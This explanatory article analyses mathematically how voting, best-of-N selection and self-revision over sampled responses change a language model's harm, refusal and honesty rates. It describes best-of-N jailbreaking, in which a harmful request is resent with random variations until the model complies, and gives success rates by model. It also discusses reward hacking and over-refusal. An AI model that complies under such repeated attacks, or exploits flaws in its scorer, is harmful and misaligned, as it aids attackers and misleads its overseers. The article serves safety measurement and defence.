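# How voting, best-of-N selection and self-revision change the safety of language model responses

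## What does it mean to aggregate sampled responses, and which safety properties are at stake?

A large language model continues text. Given a prompt, it computes a probability for every token (a word or a piece of one) in its vocabulary. The software running the model picks one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the response is complete. Because the picks are random, two runs on the same prompt usually give different responses.

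Developers can use this variation by generating several responses or drafts for one request, then applying an aggregation rule, a procedure that turns them into the single response the user sees. They usually do this to improve accuracy, but the rule can also change how often a system refuses, misleads its users or helps with something dangerous. A developer who has tested only single responses may not know how the combined system behaves.

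### Why one prompt gives many responses

The probabilities begin as raw scores, one per token. If token $i$ has score $z_i$, its probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where $T$ is the temperature, a number the developer or user sets. Suppose three candidate tokens have probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10% at a temperature of 1. At 0.5 they become roughly 91%, 7% and 2%, so the favourite nearly always wins. At 2 they become about 52%, 28% and 20%, and unlikely continuations turn up much more often. By convention, temperature zero means always taking the top-scoring token. The random picks themselves come from a number generator with a starting value, the seed. The same seed under identical conditions reproduces the same response, and a new seed generally gives a new one.

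Small differences grow because the model computes each token's probabilities from the text so far, including the tokens it has already generated. A response that opens with "Sorry" will probably refuse, and one that opens with "Never mix" will probably answer. When a request is close to the line between what a model answers and what it declines, one early token can determine whether the model answers.

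In *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale* (2026), a frozen model $M$ maps a prompt $x$ to a distribution over responses, and the system draws $N$ independent samples $y_1,\ldots,y_N$ from $M(\cdot\mid x)$ at a fixed temperature. Each sample is one whole response. "Frozen" means that the model is not retrained during the process, and "independent" means that no sample influences another. Choosing among samples can matter only if they differ, because every selection rule returns the same response when all the samples are identical.

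Systems sample several responses because even a model that usually gets a sum right will sometimes get it wrong, and further samples give the system a chance to detect the error. Researchers call this extra computation at response time test-time scaling, and they divide it into parallel and sequential methods. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (Rance, Pizzati and colleagues, 2026) describes parallel methods as those in which the model produces independent answers and the system tries to select the best. In sequential methods, each new answer builds on earlier ones.

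### Three rules applied to one request

Suppose a user asks a language model "What should I never mix with bleach?" and we sample five responses. The question is harmless and useful, but it resembles a harmful request because a correct answer names combinations that give off poisonous gas. Three responses correctly warn against ammonia and acidic cleaners such as vinegar. One refuses because the question concerns toxic gas. The fifth is long, confident and neatly laid out. It warns against ammonia but recommends adding vinegar for extra cleaning power, which is dangerous because mixing bleach and vinegar releases chlorine gas.

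**Majority voting** returns the answer, or the kind of response, that occurs most often. Yang, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Multi-Agent Debate as Test-Time Scaling*, define it by a count. If $c(a)$ is the number of samples, out of $N$, that gave the answer $a$, the rule returns

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_{a} c(a)$$

which is the answer with the highest count. The original use was in reasoning problems, under the name self-consistency. There, as *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) recounts, the system samples several chains of reasoning and votes only on the final answers extracted from them.

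Voting requires deciding whether two answers are equal, which is easy for sums but hard for prose. Hardly any two prose responses match word for word, so every candidate would get one vote. One solution, used in *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale*, is to convert each sample into a numerical representation of its meaning, group similar ones and return a representative of the largest group. *Review of Inference-Time Scaling Strategies* (Wang, Wang and Nie, 2025) describes another, universal self-consistency, which gives all the samples to a language model and asks it to pick the most consistent one.

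How finely the system groups the samples strongly affects safety. If it groups the bleach samples by the advice they give, the correct warning wins with three votes out of five. If it groups them only into "answers" and "refusals", answering wins four to one, and a system that then returned one of the four answers at random would give the dangerous vinegar advice a quarter of the time.

**Best-of-N selection** draws N samples and returns the one that a reward model, a trained scoring program, rates highest, regardless of how often its answer occurs. If the reward model gives the neat vinegar response 2.4 and the best correct response 1.9, the user gets the vinegar response, although four of the five samples did not recommend it. The literature uses the term more loosely. *PRISM* (2026) allows any predefined heuristic as the selector and groups best-of-N with voting as a "consistency-based"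 method. That label suits voting better than selection by reward model, which can return a lone outlier.

In **self-revision**, the model rewrites its own draft. Yang and colleagues write this as $o_i = p_{\text{reflect}}(q, o_{i-1})$, where the model produces draft $o_i$ from the question $q$ and its previous draft $o_{i-1}$, with a prompt to reflect and improve. Self-Refine is the best-known version. Rance and colleagues describe each of its rounds as two steps, in which the model writes a critique of the current draft and then uses the critique to revise it. The loop ends after a fixed number of rounds or when the model produces a stop signal, and the user gets the last draft.

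Suppose the first draft of the bleach response is the refusal. The critique might note that the user is asking how to stay safe, and the second draft would then give the warning. If the first draft is instead the vinegar one, the critique might identify the error or only suggest a clearer layout. The drafts are not independent, and the basic procedure does not check whether the last draft is better than the first.

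Many real systems combine these rules. For example, the procedure in *When to Vote, When to Rewrite* (2026) uses voting when the sampled answers agree. When they keep disagreeing, the model restates the problem and solves it once more.

### Reward models and safety filters

Developers use a reward model in place of human judgment, which is too slow and expensive to apply to every sample. They typically show people two responses to the same prompt, record which they prefer, and train a model to give the preferred response the higher score. In the common formulation, the predicted chance that a person prefers response $a$ to response $b$ is $1/(1+e^{-(r_a-r_b)})$, where $r_a$ and $r_b$ are the scores. Only differences between scores are meaningful. The gap of 0.5 in the bleach example means that about 62% of people are predicted to prefer the vinegar response, but best-of-N selection returns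 the top scorer every time. The score is a proxy reward, used in place of the true reward, which is the quality the developers care about (in this case, correct and safe advice).

A safety filter has a narrower task. It is a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, and it rejects responses it classifies as unsafe. Some deployed classifiers check the user's request instead of the response, or check both. Anthropic's classifiers for its model Claude Fable 5 look for misuse in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. According to Anthropic's *Working with Claude Fable 5 in Claude Cowork*, an older model takes over the response when one of them triggers. Anthropic tuned them conservatively and acknowledges that they sometimes catch harmless requests. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) describes adding a reasoning monitor on top of classifiers to review the conversation for potential harm, and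 OpenAI also acknowledges some friction for benign use.

Any filter can mistakenly pass an unsafe response or block a safe one. In a system that aggregates responses, it also matters whether the filter discards samples before the selection or checks only the selected response.

### Where laboratories use parallel sampling

Anthropic's *Claude's extended thinking* (2025) describes experiments of this kind, which used majority voting or a learned scoring model to choose among as many as 256 samples. The technique was then limited to research and was not part of the released model. In April 2026, however, OpenAI offered GPT-5.5 Pro, which the company's safety report, *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), describes as GPT-5.5 in a setting that uses parallel computation at response time. The highest setting of GPT-5.6, released that July, coordinates four agents (models that carry out a task over many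 steps with tools) in parallel by default.

Agent teams are more loosely related to these methods. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini had 16 copies of Anthropic's model work on a shared codebase. The three rules above exactly describe only copies that answer the same prompt and compete for selection, not copies that divide up a job.

According to the GPT-5.5 report, OpenAI generally treats the ordinary model's safety results as strong proxies for those of the Pro setting. It tests Pro separately only where it judges that the setting could materially change the risks or the safeguards needed. This is a reasonable way to save effort if aggregation leaves safety roughly unchanged, but that may depend on the aggregation rule and the aspect of safety being measured.

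### Four outcomes and how researchers measure them

A model **refuses** when it declines to provide what the user asked for. Testers send it harmful requests and count how often it refuses. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses a broader measure for its main tests, the safe completion rate, which is the share of cases where the model's response and actions stay within the company's policies. A safe completion doesn't have to be a refusal, because a model can answer only the harmless part of a request.

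The opposite failure is over-refusal, which means refusing a harmless request, as one of the five bleach samples does. Testers measure it with legitimate requests that touch on sensitive topics or are easy to misread, and OpenAI also looks for excessive or judgmental caveats. The rates of over-refusal and of compliance with harmful requests are informative only together, because a program that refused everything would never comply with a harmful request but would be useless. An aggregation rule that produces more refusals therefore improves safety only if the additional refusals are of requests that should be refused.

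**Honesty** covers at least three properties, and each needs its own test. The most basic is truthfulness. OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 on conversations in which users had flagged factual errors in earlier models' responses, and counted errors both per claim and per response. A rule that favours long responses could improve the per-claim count while worsening the per-response count, because a response with more claims has more chances to contain a mistake. Truthfulness also covers what a model tells users about itself, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a test for misleading claims about the model's own capabilities.

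Another property is the absence of sycophancy, or flattery of the user. A common test is to ask the same question with and without a hint of the user's opinion and count how often the answer changes to match that opinion. The last property is calibration, or how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. About 90% of the answers a model gives with 90% confidence should be right, and if only 60% are, the model is overconfident.

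**Reward hacking** means raising the proxy reward without raising the true reward. Detecting it requires both the score used for selection and an independent check, such as human ratings or known correct answers. If the score rises while the independent measure stays flat or falls, the system is selecting responses that exploit flaws in the scorer. Overoptimization is the stage at which further selection on the proxy lowers the true reward.

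Rewarding length is a familiar flaw of this sort. On HealthBench, a test of medical responses, longer answers have more chances to meet the grading criteria, which OpenAI notes can raise scores artificially. OpenAI therefore subtracts 2.99 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. Without a similar correction, a selector that used the same criteria could select padded answers over more concise ones.

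**Attack success.** A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get around a model's refusal training and obtain harmful help. Researchers send the model a set of these prompts and have a second model judge the responses. Yang and colleagues, for instance, had GPT-4o-mini score each response 0 if harmless and 1 if harmful. The average score is the attack success rate (ASR). When an attacker can try N times per request, the relevant figure is ASR@N, the share of harmful requests for which at least one of the N attempts yields a harmful response.

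The judge is a fallible classifier, and repeated sampling magnifies the effect of its false positives, because wrongly marking a single harmless response as harmful is enough to count the whole series as a successful attack. Results also depend on which layer a test covers. OpenAI runs its jailbreak evaluations on the model without the production classifiers, so those figures describe the model alone rather than the full service an attacker would face.

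### "Best-of-N" for the operator and for the attacker

In the literature, "best-of-N" refers to two procedures with opposite aims. In best-of-N selection, the system's operator draws the samples, picks the most highly rated and discards the rest. Some products let the user choose instead, but the aim is still to get a good response. OpenAI's *Command line options* for Codex, its coding agent, include a setting for one to four attempts at a task, labelled "best-of-N". In its announcement, as quoted in the forum post *Codex generates multiple responses simultaneously*, the company invites users to compare the solutions and pick the best approach.

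In a repeated-attempt attack, called best-of-N jailbreaking in the literature, the person choosing among the responses wants a harmful one. The attacker sends a forbidden request repeatedly, perhaps with small changes in spelling or wording, and stops when the model complies. The attacker doesn't need a reward model because they can read the responses themselves, and the number of earlier refusals makes no difference.

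Researchers who measure ability use a similar metric, pass@N. Under Anthropic's definition, a model passes a test if any of N attempts succeeds. ASR@N works the same way but checks whether any attempt produces harm. Defenders can report the complement, as OpenAI does for attackers who adapt over several turns of conversation, where the model succeeds only if it avoids unsafe assistance in all N attempts.

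The two procedures can also occur in the same system. If a service draws five samples per request and an attacker sends twenty variants, the model generates a hundred samples, but the attacker receives only twenty responses, each produced by applying the operator's rule to five samples. The protection this gives depends on how the rule changes the odds of a harmful response on each attempt.

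## How does each method change the odds of a harmful response?

Suppose a model has a probability $p$ of giving a harmful response to a certain prompt. For simplicity, we treat every other response as a refusal and assume that samples are independent and have the same $p$. Majority voting, best-of-N selection and self-revision can each change the overall probability of a harmful response, as can an attacker who keeps trying. We use $p = 0.3$, which is deliberately large to make the differences easy to see.

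### Repeated attempts

An attacker who sends a request $N$ times fails only if the model refuses every time. One refusal has probability $1-p$, so $N$ refusals in a row have probability $(1-p)^N$, and the chance of at least one harmful response is

$$1-(1-p)^N$$

If each attempt succeeds with probability $p = 0.3$, the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds is $1-0.7^5$, or 83%. With 25 attempts, it is 99.99%. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) uses the same formula for the chance that at least one of $N$ attempts at a problem is correct.

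Lowering $p$, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, means an attacker needs more attempts, but it doesn't stop the attack. At $p = 1\%$, an attacker still has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts, and needs 299 attempts for a 95% chance. At $p = 0.1\%$, a 95% chance takes about 3,000 attempts.

If the attempts differ in wording, each has its own probability $p_i$, and the formula becomes $1-\prod_i(1-p_i)$. For the same average probability, uneven odds help the attacker. Five attempts at 30% each give an 83% chance that at least one succeeds, while three at 10% and two at 60% give an 88% chance.

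### Majority voting

Now let the operator take a majority vote over $N$ samples, with $N$ odd. The user gets a harmful response if at least $(N+1)/2$ of the samples are harmful. Any particular sequence with $k$ harmful samples has probability $p^k(1-p)^{N-k}$, and there are $\binom{N}{k}$ such sequences, so the chance of a harmful result is

$$V_N(p)=\sum_{k=(N+1)/2}^{N}\binom{N}{k}p^k(1-p)^{N-k}$$

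The chance that a majority of samples are harmful is the upper tail of the binomial distribution, where $p$ is the chance that any one sample is harmful. With five samples at $p = 0.3$, the chance of exactly three harmful samples is 13.2%, of four 2.8% and of five 0.2%, which adds up to 16%. With 25 samples the total falls to 1.7%. At $p = 0.7$ the total is 84% with five samples and 98% with 25, so a model that usually complies with harmful requests does so almost always when it votes over many samples.

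To see why one half is the dividing line, start with $N = 2n+1$ samples and add two more. The new pair can change the result only if one side was ahead by a single sample. If refusals led by one, two harmful samples overturn the result. If harmful responses led by one, two refusals do. Subtracting the second probability from the first gives the change in the chance of harm:

$$V_{N+2}(p)-V_N(p)=\binom{2n+1}{n}\,[p(1-p)]^{n+1}\,(2p-1)$$

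For any $p$ strictly between 0 and 1, every factor except the last is positive, so each extra pair of samples lowers the chance of harm when $p$ is below one half and raises it when $p$ is above. Going from one sample to three changes that chance by $p(1-p)(2p-1)$. *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (Liu, 2026) gives the same expression for the accuracy gained from three votes. At $p = 0.3$, the chance of harm falls by 8.4 percentage points, from 30% to 21.6%, with three samples, and to 16.3% with five.

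Voting with an even number of samples requires a rule for ties. With four samples at $p = 0.3$, the chance of harm is 8% if a tie counts as a refusal, 22% if a coin toss settles it, and 35% if a tie counts as compliance, which is higher than the 30% chance with a single sample.

Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, applied the binomial formula to jailbreaks, with ties counted as refusals. Their defence copies the user's prompt $N$ times, randomly changes some characters in each copy, votes on whether the responses are harmful, and returns a response from the winning side. In their formula, $p$ is the chance that an *altered* prompt gets a harmful response. A jailbreak might work nearly every time in its original form, and voting on responses to that form would make a harmful result even more likely. But if the random changes usually break the jailbreak, $p$ falls below one half,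 and voting makes a harmful result less likely.

How far from one half is far enough? *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) gives a condition for the vote to produce a refusal with probability at least $1-\epsilon$. The chance $\alpha$ that a single sample is a refusal should satisfy

$$\alpha \ge \frac12+\sqrt{\frac{1}{2N}\ln\frac1\epsilon}$$

For 25 samples and 95% reliability, that comes to about 74%. The paper calls this a requirement, but the inequality behind it shows only that such an $\alpha$ is sufficient. In our example, $\alpha = 70\%$ is below 74%, yet the exact formula still gives a refusal 98% of the time.

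### Voting amplifies the most likely answer

The one-half threshold applies when there are only two kinds of response. With more kinds, voting converges on the most likely one, even if it accounts for well under half of the samples. The idea goes back to Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. In *Certified Self-Consistency*, Cordero-Encinar and Duncan (2025) work out how quickly voting converges for language models.

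Let the $k$ kinds of response have probabilities $p_1,\ldots,p_k$, with $p_1$ strictly the largest. For $N$ independent samples,

$$\Pr(\text{the vote does not return kind 1})\;\le\;\sum_{j=2}^{k}\Big(1-\big(\sqrt{p_1}-\sqrt{p_j}\big)^2\Big)^N$$

Every term shrinks exponentially as $N$ grows. The proof is short. Pick one rival $j$, and score each sample $+1$ if it is of kind $j$, $-1$ if it is of kind 1, and 0 otherwise. The rival can beat or tie kind 1 only if the total score $S$ is at least zero. For any $t>0$, $e^{tS}$ is never negative and is at least 1 whenever $S \ge 0$, so the chance of that event is at most the average of $e^{tS}$. Because the samples are independent, this average is the $N$th power of the average for one sample, which is

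$$1-p_1-p_j+p_je^{t}+p_1e^{-t}$$

If $p_j$ is positive, setting $e^t=\sqrt{p_1/p_j}$ minimizes this and gives the term in the theorem. If $p_j$ is zero, that kind never occurs, so it can't win. Adding up the terms for all the rivals completes the proof.

Cordero-Encinar and Duncan also show that the term for the closest rival gives the exact exponential rate for large $N$. In our two-way example, this means each extra pair of samples eventually multiplies the chance of harm by about 0.84. The bound is loose for small votes. At $N = 25$, the bound on the chance of harm is 11%, but the true chance is 1.7%.

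Voting favors the most probable answer, whether it is right or wrong. *Reasoning Planning for Language Models* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) gives bounds for both cases. If some wrong answer has a probability $p_w$ higher than the correct answer's probability $p_c$, the chance that a vote over $N$ samples returns the correct answer is at most $e^{-N(\sqrt{p_w}-\sqrt{p_c})^2}$, which goes to zero as $N$ grows. *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (Li and Long, 2026) therefore calls voting a "mode amplifier" (the mode is the most common value). Li and Long took nine samples for each of the 500 competition problems in MATH-500. A wrong answer outvoted the right one on 28.4% of problems for GPT-4.1 mini and 27.2% for the open model Qwen2.5-7B. For each model, the right answer appeared at least once but lost the vote on 6.6% of all problems. These experiments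 used mathematics problems, but the theorem applies in the same way when the most probable response is harmful.

The number of samples needed depends on the gap $\delta$ between the probabilities of the two most likely kinds. According to Cordero-Encinar and Duncan, $\frac{2}{\delta^2}\ln\frac{k-1}{\epsilon}$ samples are enough for the vote to return the most likely kind with probability $1-\epsilon$. With two kinds and $p = 0.3$, the gap is 0.4 and the formula gives 58 samples for 99% (an exact binomial calculation gives only 31). At $p = 0.45$, the gap is 0.1 and the formula gives 922. *Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms* (2025) shows that the dependence on the squared gap is unavoidable by constructing cases in which $1/\delta^2$ samples still leave a fixed chance of failure. Voting is therefore least useful for the borderline requests on which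 a model's behaviour varies most.

As in the bleach example, how responses are grouped can decide the outcome. Suppose 40% of samples are harmful, 30% are refusals and 30% are harmless partial answers. With enough samples, a vote among the three kinds will select the harmful response, even though 60% of samples are safe. If the two safe kinds are counted together, the vote will select a safe response instead. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) makes a similar point about accuracy, that merging different forms of the same answer can make the correct answer win. Yang and colleagues left voting out of their safety experiments on multi-agent debate because they considered it ill-defined for such tasks.

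### Best-of-N selection with good and bad rankings

The effect of best-of-N selection depends on how the reward model ranks the samples. If the model scores every refusal above every harmful response, the user gets a harmful response only when all $N$ samples are harmful. That has probability $p^N$, or 0.24% for five samples at $p = 0.3$. Even at $p = 0.7$, where voting makes a harmful response more likely, a perfect ranking cuts the chance of one to 17% with five samples.

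If the scores are unrelated to harm, selection is effectively a random draw and the probability of a harmful response stays at $p$. If every harmful response scores above every refusal, selection returns a harmful response whenever at least one sample is harmful. The probability is then $1-(1-p)^N$, or 83%, so a single request gives an attacker the same odds as five attempts without selection. A reward model trained only to prefer helpful answers could come close to this ranking, since its training does little to favor refusals.

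All three results follow from a formula that Iyengar derives for correct answers and that applies equally to harmful ones. If no two scores are equal, the chance that the top-scoring sample is harmful is

$$P_N = N\,p\;\mathbb{E}\big[H(Y)^{N-1}\big]$$

Here $Y$ is the score of a random harmful response, and $H(y)$ is the probability that a random sample, harmful or not, scores below $y$. Each of the $N$ samples is harmful with probability $p$, and a harmful sample is selected if the other $N-1$ all score lower. If the scores are unrelated to harm, $H(Y)$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the average of its $(N-1)$th power is $1/N$ and $P_N = p$. A perfect ranking spreads $H(Y)$ evenly between 0 and $p$, which gives $P_N = p^N$. An inverted ranking spreads it evenly between $1-p$ and 1, which gives $P_N = 1-(1-p)^N$.

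| Rule | $p=0.3$, $N=5$ | $p=0.3$, $N=25$ | $p=0.7$, $N=5$ | $p=0.7$, $N=25$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated attempts, or inverted ranking | 83% | 99.99% | 99.8% | nearly 100% |
| Uninformative ranking | 30% | 30% | 70% | 70% |
| Majority voting | 16% | 1.7% | 84% | 98% |
| Perfect ranking | 0.24% | nearly 0% | 17% | 0.01% |

Real reward models fall somewhere in between, and their average accuracy is a poor guide to what happens. Imagine one that scores 90% of harmful responses below every refusal, but is fooled by the remaining 10% and scores them above every refusal. Given one refusal and one harmful response, it picks the refusal 90% of the time. At $p = 0.3$, 3% of all samples are harmful ones that fool it and 27% are harmful ones that don't. The user gets a harmful response if at least one sample fools the reward model, or if every sample is of the harmful kind that doesn't, so the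 probability is

$$P_N=(1-0.97^N)+0.27^N$$

The chance of a harmful response falls from 30% with one sample to 11% with three, then rises to 14% with five, 53% with 25 and 95% with 100. The first few extra samples help mainly by making it likely that there is a refusal to choose. Later samples mainly increase the chance of a harmful response that the selector wrongly prefers, which is a small example of overoptimization.

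Iyengar shows that for large $N$, only the responses with the very highest scores matter. If most of those are harmful, best-of-N selection will return harmful responses no matter how well the reward model sorts the rest. Testers also need to compare responses to the same prompt, because those are the only comparisons best-of-N selection makes. On SWE-Bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, Iyengar found that a correct solution outscored a wrong one 79% of the time across pooled tasks, but 75% of the time within a single task.

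### Selection by the operator against repetition by the attacker

If each request has probability $r$ of a harmful response under the operator's rule, an attacker who sends $M$ independent variants succeeds at least once with probability $1-(1-r)^M$. In the earlier case of twenty variants with five samples each, voting at $p = 0.3$ lowers $r$ to 16%, but the attacker still succeeds 97% of the time. A perfect ranking would lower the attacker's success rate to 4.7%. Voting over 25 samples per request lowers it to 30%, but the operator has to generate 500 samples in total.

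Nearly halving the chance of a harmful response to each request would be a real improvement for ordinary users but would do almost nothing against someone prepared to try twenty times.

### Self-revision as a two-state chain

The drafts in self-revision are not independent, so the formulas for parallel samples don't apply. A simple alternative is to treat each draft as being in one of two states, refusal or compliance. Let $a$ be the chance that one round of revision turns a refusal into a harmful response, and $b$ the chance that it turns a harmful response into a refusal. If $h_t$ is the probability that the draft is harmful after $t$ rounds, then

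$$h_{t+1}=(1-b)\,h_t+a\,(1-h_t)$$

The first term covers harmful drafts that stay harmful, and the second covers refusals that give way. The share stops changing when the two flows are equal, meaning $a(1-h)=bh$. Solving for $h$ gives the limit $L=a/(a+b)$. Subtracting $L$ from both sides of the recurrence shows that each round multiplies the distance to the limit by $1-a-b$, so

$$h_t=L+(1-a-b)^t\,(p-L)$$

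When $a+b$ is strictly between 0 and 2, the starting value $p$ affects how long the process takes to approach its limit, but not the limit itself.

Two sets of made-up rates show how differently this can go, both starting from $p = 0.3$:

| Illustrative rates | Start | After 4 rounds | After 16 rounds | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a=0.04$, $b=0.02$ | 30% | 38% | 53% | 67% |
| $a=0.01$, $b=0.10$ | 30% | 22% | 12% | 9% |

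In the first row, each round of revision has only a 4% chance of turning a refusal into a harmful response, which would be easy to miss in a test of one revision. But after 16 rounds, more than half of the responses are harmful. Starting from a much safer model only delays this increase. With $p = 1\%$ and the same rates, the harmful share still reaches 42% after 16 rounds.

Revision raises the harmful share whenever $p$ is below $a/(a+b)$, even if the model is much more likely to withdraw a harmful draft than to abandon a refusal. With the second row's rates, where $b$ is ten times $a$, and a starting $p$ of 5%, the harmful share rises towards 9%. Nearly all the drafts are refusals, so 1% of them is more drafts than 10% of the few harmful ones. Yang and colleagues counted almost twice as many changes from refusal to compliance as the reverse, but $a$ and $b$ can't be read directly from such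 counts, which also depend on how many drafts started in each state.

Two papers have tested this chain on correct and incorrect answers, though neither tested it on refusals. In *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) estimated the two rates from a single round of revision and used them to predict accuracy over five rounds. The predicted curves closely followed the measured ones across eight models and eight datasets. The researchers also varied the initial accuracy and found that the final accuracy converged to the same level, as the formula predicts. In *MarkovScale*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared predicted and actual limits for one small reasoning model on five mathematics benchmarks and found an average error of 2.88%. Three of the five errors were 0.1% or less, so the other two must have averaged about 7%. The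 fit is good for such a simple chain, but an error of 7% is too large to tell whether harm would settle at 2% or 9%.

### Where the assumptions fail

The assumption that all prompts have the same $p$ is the most easily violated. Iyengar gives an example from MATH, a larger set of competition problems, where the open model Llama-3-8B succeeds on 27% of attempts on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts per problem would solve 96% of them. The measured rates for each problem give only 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. An average compliance rate can similarly overstate how many harmful prompts would succeed after repeated attempts.

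The average harm rate can also hide whether voting makes harmful responses more or less common. Liu shows that with unlimited votes, accuracy approaches the share of examples that the model gets right more than half the time (those at exactly one half count half). Suppose 40% of prompts have $p = 0.6$ and the rest have $p = 0.1$. The average is again 30%, but voting gives 28% harmful responses with five samples, 34% with 25 and 40% in the limit. If 30% of prompts always produce harm and the others never do, neither voting nor a perfect ranking changes the harm rate. Liu also proposes a check that requires only two samples per prompt. Applied to safety, a three-way vote is certain to reduce harm if pairs with exactly one harmful response are more than twice as common as pairs with two.

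Differences in $p$ between prompts also explain much of what people call shared errors between samples. Separate samples from one model on one prompt can be independent and still nearly all be wrong, because $p$ is high for that prompt. Samples can also fail to be independent, and Liu mentions reused server state and feedback between calls as possible causes. Using several models doesn't necessarily help. Iyengar found a correlation of 0.80 between the solve rates of Llama-3-8B and Google's Gemma-7B across problems, and a third of the wrong answers on MATH-500 fooled at least six of eight AI judges. Such a panel gives far less protection than eight independent judges would.

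Both problems also occur in self-revision, in a different form. Yang, Zhang and colleagues gave the model only its latest answer at each round, so it is reasonable to assume that only that answer affects the next one. A chat assistant usually has the whole conversation in its prompt, including earlier refusals and critiques, so $a$ and $b$ may change from round to round. They may also differ between prompts. If $b = 0.02$ throughout, but $a$ is 0.08 for half of the prompts and zero for the other half, the average $a$ is 0.04 and the formula gives a limit of 67%. The true limit is 40%, because half of the prompts settle at 80% and the others at zero.

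## Why do refusals fail when a request is repeated many times?

Even without an attacker, a model can refuse a harmful request on one run and comply with it on the next. Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how often this happens by sending 876 harmful requests, without any jailbreak text, to four fairly small open models. Each model received every request 20 times, at four temperatures with five random seeds each. A separate judge model labelled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Larsen counted a request as having flipped if its 20 responses from a model did not all get the same label.

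For the open model Llama 3.1 8B, 32% of requests flipped. That figure depends on the judge, which was a larger Llama model. With Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge of the same responses, it fell to 27%, and the four models ranged from 18% to 28%. The flip rate also rose with temperature. These are the shares of requests that flipped across the five seeds at each setting, again with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge:

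| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 12.0% | 9.2% | 7.8% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 17.6% | 15.4% | 13.9% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 18.6% | 20.1% | 16.8% |
| 1.0 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 18.4% | 22.8% | 19.4% |

Some requests flip even at temperature zero, where the software always takes the top-scoring token and repeated responses should in principle be identical. Qwen 2.5 gave five identical responses to only 17.6% of requests, probably because of tiny rounding differences in the processors' arithmetic. The judge gave mixed labels to nine of these 154 requests, so at least nine of the model's 81 flips at temperature zero came from the judge. For Llama, the same check found only one case in 643.

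Many of the flips were fairly mild. If partial compliance counts as refusal, the average flip rate across the four models drops from 24.9% to 11.4%. Llama's instability was concentrated in requests for copyrighted text, where what counts as harm is debatable. For 89% of those requests, fewer than 16 of the 20 responses had the same label, while none of the 15 self-harm requests was that unstable. More flipping didn't mean more compliance, since full compliance was lowest at temperature 1.

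Larsen estimates that an attacker would typically need only two tries to get full compliance, but only for the 13% of model and request pairs in which the model had already complied at least once in 20 runs. Any such pair has an estimated success rate of at least 5%, so the estimated number of tries was almost certain to be low. The estimate doesn't cover requests that a model refused all 20 times, which need far more attempts to study.

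### Repeating requests on purpose

In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) tested 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test set. They sent each request up to 10,000 times, with random surface variations, until the model gave a harmful response. An automated judge flagged possible successes, which the researchers then reviewed by hand. Manual review matters a lot with so many attempts, because a judge that wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless responses would raise at least one false alarm in 39% of runs of 100 attempts.

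When the researchers sent each plain request once, Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with one of the 159 (0.6%). When they sent random variations of each request, it complied with 41% of the requests within 100 attempts and 78% within 10,000. GPT-4o reached 89%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro, the most resistant of the main commercial models, reached 50%. These models date from 2024, so the figures don't indicate how current models would do.

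Resending the unchanged request also worked, but on the three models compared, 500 varied attempts had a success rate 3.5 to 22 times as high as 500 identical ones. Setting the temperature to zero was a weak defence because the variations in the prompt still supplied randomness. It lowered the final success rate by 0.7% for Claude 3 Opus and by 27.7% for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

Hughes and colleagues found that the success rate grew in a regular way, close to the law

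$$-\log(\mathrm{ASR@}N)=aN^{-b}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted separately for each model (and have nothing to do with the revision rates in the previous section). This is a power law, which appears as a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a line through the results at 100 and 10,000 attempts gives $b \approx 0.28$. Each tenfold increase in attempts then cuts the left-hand side nearly in half, which puts the success rate at about 62% for 1,000 attempts.

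The law also gave useful forecasts. The researchers used the first 1,000 attempts to predict success rates for text at 10,000 attempts, with an average error of 4.4 percentage points. The average error across text, image and audio forecasts was 4.6 points. However, the forecasts were consistently too low for the models that turned out to be most vulnerable, and underestimating risk is worse than overestimating it in a safety estimate.

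### Successful prompts often fail the second time

An attack prompt that works once often fails when it is sent again. Hughes and colleagues sent successful prompts another 100 times each. At temperature 1, the prompts produced harmful responses only about 30% of the time for text, 25% for images and 15% for audio. The paper's introduction gives a figure of 20%, but its results for six text models average 29%, from 15% for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 46% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

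The 30% rate at which successful prompts work again suggests that the attack works partly by finding versions of a request with an unusually high chance of success, and partly by chance. If the variations made no difference, a prompt that had worked once would be no more likely to work again than any other version of the same request, and if they alone determined the outcome, it would work every time.

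A jailbreak that works only some of the time is still dangerous, because an attacker needs the harmful response only once. The inconsistency is more of a problem for the developer than for the attacker. If a reported jailbreak works 30% of the time, there is a 17% chance that the model will refuse all five of a developer's attempts to reproduce it, and the developer may wrongly conclude that the problem is fixed.

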